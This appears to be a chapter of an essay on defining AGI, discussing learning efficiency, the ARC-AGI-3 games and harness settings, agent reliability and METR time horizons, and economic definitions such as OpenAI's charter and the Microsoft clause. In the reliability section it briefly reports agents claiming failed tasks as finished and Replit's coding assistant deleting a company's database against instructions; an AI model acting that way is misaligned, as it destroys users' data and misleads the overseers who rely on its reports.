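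Two chess masters may play equally well even though one learned in a year and the other took longer. This difference matters little in chess, because both already have the skill and the rules hardly ever change. But if the rules changed tomorrow so that knights could move twice in a turn, the master who learned in a year would probably adapt sooner. For anyone who thinks general intelligence is the ability to handle the next unfamiliar task, this difference matters more than the players' equal skill at the old game.

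Chen and colleagues could accept this and keep their view, since an account based on competence has to include learning among the required abilities anyway. They would only have to deny that abilities count for less when they are learned slowly.

The example also obscures a difference between people and LLMs. A woman who took ten years to master chess may well be slow at the next board game too, since she will learn it in much the same way. An LLM acquires its general abilities in training but usually learns a new task from the text in its context window, so it can learn the task quickly even if its training was extremely wasteful. The amount of text an LLM was trained on is therefore poor evidence of how well it will handle something new.

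### A child's words and a model's words

Large language models train on far more words than a child hears. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba reported training its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or at least 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

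Elisa Freschi, a philosopher commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the chess example misses the significance of this gap. She argues that the simplest explanation is that a baby recognises patterns while an LLM learns from the sheer amount of data. Another commenter, David Duffy, agreed that children learn from much less data but asked whether this makes the two processes impossible to compare. Joshua Harris replied that it seemed to be strong evidence that they cannot be compared.

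The gap in learning efficiency between children and LLMs is good evidence that they learn differently. It doesn't show that LLMs fail to recognise patterns, since Othello-GPT did learn to track the state of the board, although it needed 20 million games. Millière and Rathkopf describe a bias in judging success, where people treat an unfamiliar way of achieving an ability as proof that the ability is missing.

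The comparison also understates the model's learning efficiency in one respect, because part of the extra text covered things that the child never learns. The child acquires one or two languages and a teenager's knowledge of the world, whereas Qwen3's training covered more than a hundred languages, program code and a great deal of science.

Defenders of LLMs add that children get far more input than words alone. Children see, touch and taste things, and adults respond to what they say. This must help, but children born blind also learn to talk, so sight cannot account for the whole difference in learning efficiency.

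### Did evolution train the child?

Another reply is that evolution shaped a child's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so a fair count of her training would include what her ancestors went through. Babies do seem to be born with some basic assumptions about objects, numbers and other agents, while a neural network normally begins with random weights.

But genes can pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That has to cover the rest of the body as well as the brain. The weights of a large LLM can take up hundreds of times as much space. Genes also can't contain the vocabulary of English, because a baby from anywhere can learn any language. Evolution could have passed on a very good way of learning, but that is what the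 critics say LLMs lack.

Counting evolution as part of a child's training explains some of the gap in learning efficiency between children and models, but not all of it. The size of the gap matters less to the definition of AGI than it seems to. If evolution counts as training for the child, then a model's training can count as part of its inheritance, and it is fair to compare the two only from the point when both meet something new. If evolution doesn't count, the child has learned from very little, but that describes how she became intelligent rather than what intelligence is.

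Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that need the entire internet therefore doesn't show that learning efficiency is part of what general intelligence is. It is reasonable as a point about what helps produce general intelligence, since a system that learns as a child does would be cheaper to build and might learn other things better too.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a system learns a new task. The Foundation's two earlier benchmarks used static puzzles like the ones Cognizant's network solved, and by July 2026 the best models scored above 90% on both. ARC-AGI-3 instead contains 135 small video games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls, the rules or how to win.

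*ARC-AGI-3* describes games designed without letters, numbers or cultural symbols such as green for "go". The games draw only on simple ideas about objects, space, physics and things that pursue goals. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

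Level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score for a level depends on the square of the ratio between the human baseline's actions and the system's. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 50 gets 4%, so blind trial and error earns almost nothing. A system that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than full marks on a level, but not on a whole game. Levels are weighted by their number, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

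*VISTA* (2026) reports that the human figures come from 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, with a 30-minute limit, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each one. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

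The average person scores below that baseline, because people who get stuck earn nothing for the remaining levels and the formula penalises slow players heavily. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The blogger Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, but cites no figures. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but if its estimate is roughly right, a requirement of 100% would fail the equal-treatment test, as it did on the Hendrycks scale.

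When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had first reported 0.25%, when the baseline was the second-best of ten players rather than the median. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, closing most of a gap that had looked fundamental in spring.

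### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The Foundation tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness works in the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six settings for how much the model reasons, including these four:

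| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had explained in July why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. After every move, the harness then in use discarded the reasoning that had led to it. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is room for about 42 full grids of 4,096 cells at one character per cell. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

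A cook would have similar trouble if she forgot her thoughts after every step and had only a note saying "added vinegar, stirred". She might add more vinegar, or spend ten minutes working out why she had added it. Watching her would tell an observer little about how fast she could learn a recipe under normal conditions.

The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under equal conditions. The Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers kept their thoughts between moves. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This requirement is hard to derive, because no account of general intelligence implies that a system must learn while losing most of its reasoning.

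A harness can still make a score misleading when it supplies a strategy that researchers, not the model, designed. In one early test, such a harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out such custom help but accepts general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for the benchmark. Keeping a model's own reasoning meets this standard.

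Some of the criticism of the 99.9% score was right. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. This comparison exaggerated the improvement. Others were suspicious because, as Live Science reports, an early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%. Both scores are in ARC Prize's results, for different reasoning settings. OpenAI may have chosen the better one, but it made little difference, since Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Adapter at every setting.

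### Fewer moves at a higher price

With the Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. It found instead that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

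This is strong evidence that Astra can learn some new tasks from very little experience, but it doesn't show that Astra learns efficiently in every sense. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, the score doesn't count computation inside the system. A player who considers a thousand possible moves before making one is scored as having used one action.

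Astra did something like this in a separate trial in which it could write and run programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. People also plan this way in their heads, though on a much smaller scale. The scoring rewards such planning because in many real situations a wrong move does more harm than taking longer to think.

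However, the Astra run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $342 each. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted and another $5 per game finished, so Astra cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a person who finished it. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with the cost of the electricity a brain would use, about 0.07 cents per game. That comparison is unfair because a model's price also covers chips, buildings and profit.

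Prices are an unreliable measure of efficiency because OpenAI could halve them without changing how intelligent its models are. It charges 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol. Live Science reports that on a set of general evaluations, Astra cost about 75% more per task than Sol, even though it produced about 10% fewer tokens.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize considers Astra's result a major milestone but points out that the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a definite way to win. Real tasks often have neither property. For a cook, the same oven temperature can bake one loaf well and burn the next, and guests may disagree about what they want.

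This caution is consistent with the Foundation's original standard. The Foundation warned about perfect scores when it launched the benchmark, at which point no model had reached 1%. Its definition also covers any skill a human can acquire, and 135 grid games are a small sample of those. The Foundation plans harder benchmarks, perhaps including open-ended innovation, but it can add a new test without changing its definition.

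Models may also have practised on similar games. Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so developers could have trained them on similar puzzles. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games. The Decoder reports that its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell from this test what data Anthropic used.

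If that happened, the models would score lower under Chollet's formula. They would still have had to work out the rules of the private games, which were deliberately made different from the public ones. People who have played many video games have a similar advantage, and nobody excluded them from the human tests.

Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, published in November, argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. The Foundation had concluded in spring that perception was not limiting the leading models, because Opus 4.6 could nearly master a game once it had a suitable strategy. If the newer paper is right, some of the low scores reflected trouble reading the grids, and scores have risen since then partly because models read them better.

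### How much efficiency is enough?

The Foundation's definition requires an AGI to learn every skill as efficiently as a human can. That is too strict as a condition for general intelligence. One person may pass a driving test after 20 lessons and another after 100, but this doesn't show that the slower learner lacks general intelligence. Likewise, a machine that could learn anything a person can, but needed five times as many examples, could still be generally intelligent.

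The case would be different for a system that needed five million times as many examples, because most new tasks don't provide that many. A doctor facing an unknown disease may have only a dozen patients, and someone learning to cook for a family can perhaps fail three times before the family orders food instead. A system that needed thousands of attempts would fail at such tasks, however skilled it might become with more practice. So any account that expects a general intelligence to cope with new tasks has to require some efficiency in learning them. This requirement passes the derivation test, because the limits come from the tasks and would exist even if nobody had built an LLM.

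A system can sometimes make up for inefficient learning by other means. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, so it hardly matters if it learns little from each one. Astra used computation in place of moves. But this works only if the system can simulate the task well enough, which is impossible for a disease that nobody understands.

The competence view requires enough efficiency to learn what people can learn in the time available, while neither Wang nor Legg and Hutter set a minimum. Only Chollet proposes measuring efficiency itself, and his formula gives a scale with no threshold for general intelligence. Anyone who wants a threshold has to specify which tasks the system will face and how many mistakes it may make.

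Computing time matters in the same limited way. A model that took a year to decide how to respond to a kitchen fire would be useless for that task, even if its answer was perfect. Whether a faster chip would make the model more intelligent or only quicker depends on whether the definition of intelligence counts thinking time, as Wang's does and Legg and Hutter's does not.

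## Reliability

A system can learn a task quickly and still fail at it one time in five. Critics of current models often say a real AGI would be more reliable, and defenders answer that people make mistakes too. Both tend to treat reliability as one quantity, although a system can be reliable in one respect but not in another.

### Kinds of reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated these respects separately, because an average success rate is a poor guide to whether a plane is safe. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the engineers' categories to AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a database.

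| Property | Question | A cook who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | How often does the system succeed? | Spoils many of her dishes |
| Consistency | Does it get the same result each time it tries the same task? | Makes a perfect omelette on Monday and ruins one on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed if the wording or conditions change slightly? | Can make "scrambled eggs" but not "eggs, scrambled" |
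| Predictability | Does its confidence show where it is likely to be wrong? | Serves raw chicken as confidently as cooked |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Sets fire to the kitchen when a sauce goes wrong |

Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of solving each task. Users of the first agent soon learn which two tasks to do themselves, but users of the second have to check all of its work.

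Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The steady agent scores 1 on every task, and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so consistency is only valuable when combined with accuracy.

The team tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 research questions and 26 customer-service tasks. Each agent tried every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

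Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and includes no model as recent as Astra.

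### Competence and performance

A single failure does not show that a system lacks an ability, as the distinction between competence and performance implies. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of an English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday", who usually knows the right form, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

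Both sides of the AGI debate can abuse the distinction between competence and performance. A defender can credit every success to the model's competence and blame every failure on a bad prompt. A critic can dismiss every success as memorisation and treat every failure as a missing ability, yet excuse a tired accountant for the same mistake. Millière and Rathkopf observe that psychologists apply the distinction in both directions to people, but that researchers use it almost exclusively to doubt the successes of LLMs. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner discusses a related habit he calls "anthropofabulation", which means scoring an animal or a machine against an inflated picture of what humans can do.

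Machines need wider testing than people. The blog post *Performance and Competence* relays the roboticist Rodney Brooks's point that one sophisticated skill is weaker evidence of other skills in a machine than in a person. But this does not justify assuming that a machine lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability.

The best way to judge an excuse for a failure is to remove the supposed obstacle and test again. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't understand gravity or that they have poor control of their hands. To test them without relying on hand control, psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects floated without support. The babies stared longer at those objects, which suggests that they had expected the objects to fall.

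Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers don't learn to speak, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the vocal tract alone doesn't explain why chimpanzees fail to learn language.

The same approach works for LLMs. In one study, models did worse on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, which looked like a failure to reason by analogy. Other researchers replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions, which LLMs did badly without a tool. Their reply is worth taking seriously because anyone can test it by giving a model the tool and seeing whether the failure disappears.

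Inconsistency is harder to excuse, because if an agent solves a task in three attempts out of five, with the same wording and tools each time, there is no obvious obstacle to remove. We forgive a speaker's slip, such as "swimmed", partly because she would correct it if she heard herself. An agent that reports a failed task as finished has not corrected its error, which weakens the case for treating the failure as a slip.

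### How errors compound

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail most 100-step tasks if every step has to go right. Its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that each one ruins the task. In real work, some errors can usually be repaired, as when a cook dilutes an oversalted soup. If an agent repairs nine out of ten of its errors, its effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repairing errors can therefore help as much as avoiding them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the AI evaluation group METR attributed models' growing ability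 to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

Errors can also make later errors more likely, for instance if a wrong figure stays in the context window and the agent keeps relying on it. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure accelerates over long runs, and that performance can collapse within 16 steps when an agent directs itself. The paper's projections need caution, though, because it gives an average success rate of 61% per step but projects 42% success after eight steps, whereas multiplying the per-step rates would give about 2%.

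### What METR's time horizons measure

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes human experts. It fits a curve to an agent's results on more than a hundred software tasks to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed at a chosen rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this length, called the time horizon, for success rates of 50% and 80%. A horizon of one hour means that the agent should succeed at the chosen rate on tasks that take an expert an hour, though the agent itself may need more or less time.

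On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Although these figures are now out of date, they still show how much shorter the tasks had to be for the model to succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%.

The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a simple way to relate the two horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggests that an agent has a fixed risk of failing in each minute that a human would need. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For a task of length t and a half-life h:

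Success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life, h, is the same as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. Opus 4.5 had a half-life of 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes, less than a third of that.

Perhaps an agent is most likely to fail early in a task, for instance by misunderstanding the instructions, and is less likely to fail after a good start. Ord moved towards this explanation in 2026 and gave up the constant failure rate. Another analyst, Hamilton, fitted curves with a shape parameter that is 1 if the risk of failure is constant and lower if the risk falls over time. The parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

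But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same gap. If an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant risk of failure within each task, its 50% horizon is 87 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 14 minutes. A single half-life with the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 28 minutes. The mixture's 80% horizon is shorter because the agent fails many of the hard tasks even when they are short.

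Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve like METR's, however precise, cannot rule out a risk that rises during a task. Repeated attempts give more information. If the risk per minute is constant, succeeding at a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at an equally tricky four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for one. In METR's data it is a little less than half.

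Taken at face value, this suggests that the risk rises during a task, contrary to the explanation Ord now prefers. Zhao warns that the time a task takes humans may be only a loose measure of how hard it is for an AI. The results for the newer task set also depend on how METR obtained the human times.

Part of the gap may also come from the method, because METR fits one smooth curve to tasks of all lengths. An unexpected failure on a very short task makes the curve flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one. A commenter in the forum thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* drew the odd conclusion that Claude might have had a lower 50% horizon if it had succeeded at the 15-second tasks.

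The gap between 50% and 80% horizons predates Opus 4.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, reported 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. METR had too little data to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%, which matter most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

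### Newer horizons and METR's warnings

When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to about 5 hours 20 minutes. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for that figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR with too few failures to set an upper limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

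Huxiu argues against calling GPT-6 an AGI by citing a drop in time horizon, the length of tasks a model can complete, from 12 hours at 50% success to 70 minutes at 80%. The 12 hours match METR's estimate for the older Opus 4.6, so the comparison may have little bearing on Astra. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be almost four hours instead of 70 minutes. The gap was about as large, relative to the 50% horizon, as it had been for Opus 4.5.

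In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgment. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

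The difference between well-defined tests and real work may be even larger. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's own data that the 80% horizon for work inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend suggests. He attributes this to the changing goals of real work and the lack of automatic checks for success. If he is right, METR's horizons are useful for comparing models on well-defined software tasks but are poor forecasts of how long an agent can work in an office without help.

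### Do people know when they are wrong?

Chen and colleagues don't think false statements disqualify LLMs. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, they point out that people have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often state them with confidence. They are clearly right, by the equal-treatment test, that a general intelligence can make mistakes.

A commenter at Daily Nous replied that human mistakes are easier to anticipate. He argued that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, and that her errors would probably be more frequent and more serious beyond that point, but that an LLM's errors are "completely unpredictable". Elisa Freschi added that LLMs make kinds of mistakes that people don't. This matters because we have designed our checks around human error. For example, an editor knows which words writers tend to misspell, but may not think to check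 whether a book in the bibliography exists.

A system's ability to recognize when it may be wrong involves both calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, for example if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. It discriminates well if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a system that succeeds at seven tasks out of ten and reports 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the three failures.

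Rabanser and colleagues found something close to this. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research questions, where it got worse in some of the newest models. So "completely unpredictable" is too strong, but a newer model may give a fair estimate of how often it fails and still be poor at identifying its failures.

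The team didn't test people, who are not a high standard. In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people were often wrong about general-knowledge answers they felt certain of. Weather forecasters do much better when they give the chance of rain, probably because they make many similar forecasts and learn the next day whether they were right. The imagined professor may therefore know her limits well in her own field and badly elsewhere.

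The study of news sources by Loru, Quattrociocchi and colleagues gives the commenter some support, since the models tended to stay confident where people became unsure. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding invented facts on the Hendrycks scale. Chen and colleagues say such errors have since become less common, but this doesn't show whether newer models detect the remaining errors. Fable identified none of the weaknesses in Mollick's literature course until he pointed them out.

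### What having an ability requires

The success rate an ability requires depends on the task and on how well people usually do it. A baseball player who gets a hit in three of every ten attempts is an excellent batter, but someone who adds two numbers correctly three times out of ten can't add.

An agent that has an ability should succeed clearly more often than chance when it tries under normal conditions, and should keep doing so when irrelevant details change. If it can cancel a subscription when a customer writes "cancel my subscription" but not when she writes "end my plan", its ability is narrower than cancelling subscriptions. This minimum requirement passes the derivation test because it applies equally to people, animals and machines. It also passes the equal-treatment test as long as it allows some failures, since people misread instructions too.

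Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This could be an even weaker requirement, depending on how much help those conditions include. An agent with a 1% chance of proving a theorem has a 63% chance of doing it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If a program can check the proofs, the agent and the program together can prove theorems, though they may need many attempts. But a mathematician who has to read all 100 attempts to find the correct proof is supplying part of the ability herself.

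Nobody writes a book or runs an investigation without making mistakes. A system that couldn't find and fix its errors would need almost perfect accuracy at every step of such a long task. Any account that expects a general intelligence to do long tasks must therefore require some ability to notice and correct mistakes, though an outside check such as a calculator can help. Not every ability requires good calibration, since an overconfident surgeon can still operate well.

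Deployment can require much higher reliability than general intelligence does. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but a pilot whose own reliability fell far short of that would still be generally intelligent. A thermostat can be extremely reliable without being intelligent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the required reliability should rise with an agent's autonomy. An assistant that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be useful if somebody checks its work, but not if it issues refunds on its own or can delete a company's database, as Replit's coding assistant did against instructions.

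Airlines reach their standard with fallible people by having them check one another. If two pilots each miss one error in ten, independently of each other, one error in a hundred gets past both. Several AI agents could check one another in the same way, but copies of one model may miss the same errors. Zhao cites a finding that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at one of METR's tasks either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A second attempt by the same model is therefore a weaker check than a second pilot.

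## Economic value and landmark discoveries

Companies want reliable systems because they want finished work. Some people go further and say that an AGI, by definition, must do most of the work that employers pay for or make a discovery on the scale of Einstein's.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard identifies two requirements in this definition, breadth and autonomy, but there is also a third, that the systems outperform humans.

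Autonomy means that nobody has to direct every step. A translation program that needs an editor to approve each sentence lacks it, however good its translations are. "Outperform" means doing better than people, but the charter doesn't specify whether that means the average adult, the average professional or the best professional. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of what employers spend on wages.

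Because the charter's definition uses the plural "systems", thousands of narrow programs, one for each job, might together satisfy it even if none of them were general. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft has almost the same wording but uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of an item from The Verge.

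The charter defines AGI to explain what OpenAI wants all of humanity to benefit from, not to offer a theory of intelligence, so it is natural for the definition to mention the effect on work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI now puts less emphasis on AGI in the principles Sam Altman published in April 2026.

### The $100 billion threshold

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100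 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems also had to outperform humans. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The threshold fails the derivation test badly as an account of intelligence. The figure came from a limit on investors' returns, so if they had negotiated for half as much, a system could have qualified as an AGI at half the profit. The threshold made more sense as a contract term. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration. A profit threshold at least gave both sides a figure that their accountants could dispute.

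The companies then gradually reduced the consequences of declaring AGI. Under terms that OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would verify any claim of AGI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would end, but Microsoft would still keep its rights to models and products through 2032. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed, but did not repeat it. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. If he is right, Microsoft lost nothing when Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era five months later.

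### Why judge a machine by its work?

A serious argument for requiring economic value is that it is much harder to fake than a benchmark score. Developers can train a model for a benchmark, but thousands of paying customers want different things and notice when a product doesn't work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that many compare new models with older ones, not with people. They think this helps explain why AI's benchmark scores have grown faster than its effect on the economy.

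Governments also have to plan for that effect. A finance minister who expects machines to replace half of all office workers needs to think about taxes and unemployment benefits, whether or not the machines understand anything. A definition of AGI that ignored work would be almost useless to her.

This is a good reason to measure work, but the value of work depends on much more than the worker. A restaurant may go bankrupt because the city has dug up the street outside, even though its cook is as good as ever. Robots show the same gap between ability and economic value. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. However, they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. If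 wages doubled, the share would rise immediately without any change in the robots.

A system could even lose its status as AGI by making the work it does cheaper. Suppose a town spends $60 million a year on desk work and $40 million on nursing. A system that outperforms people at all the desk work and none of the nursing covers 60% of the valuable work, so it qualifies. But because the system is cheap, the town soon spends only $20 million on desk work, while still spending $40 million on nursing. The system now covers only a third of the valuable work and no longer qualifies.

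Using the prices of a fixed year, as statisticians do to remove the effect of inflation, would make the definition stable. But the definition would then amount to a list of weighted tasks, which the competence view already has. The weights would come from wages, so unpaid work such as raising one's own children would count for nothing. It is also hard to see why a task should count for more in a definition of intelligence because it paid well in 2018.

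The demand also fails the equal-treatment test. An excellent surgeon would be a poor roofer, tax adviser and Portuguese translator. Nobody outperforms professionals at most kinds of work, and few people would outperform even the average adult at most jobs. Many generally intelligent people, such as pensioners, do no paid work.

### Three measures of valuable work

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval takes tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can complete office work that involves several programs, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar, while following a company's rules.

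| Measure | Tasks | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts devised, about 7 hours each for a professional | Experts, who compare the result with a professional's | 74% as good or better (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real projects, about 29 hours each | People, who compare the result with the freelancer's | 41.3% as good or better (Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
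| AutomationBench | Workflows in sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and personnel | A program, which checks the final state of the records | 41.4% (Astra, September 2026) |

The similar scores in the last two rows are a coincidence, since the benchmarks count different things. In February, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reported top scores of 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index, though both are meant to measure economically valuable work. On GDPval, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work outright to the professionals' in 60% of cases. Someone using GDPval as the measure of "most economically valuable work" could therefore have concluded in February that a model had met the criterion, even though the Remote Labor Index showed AI was far from meeting it.

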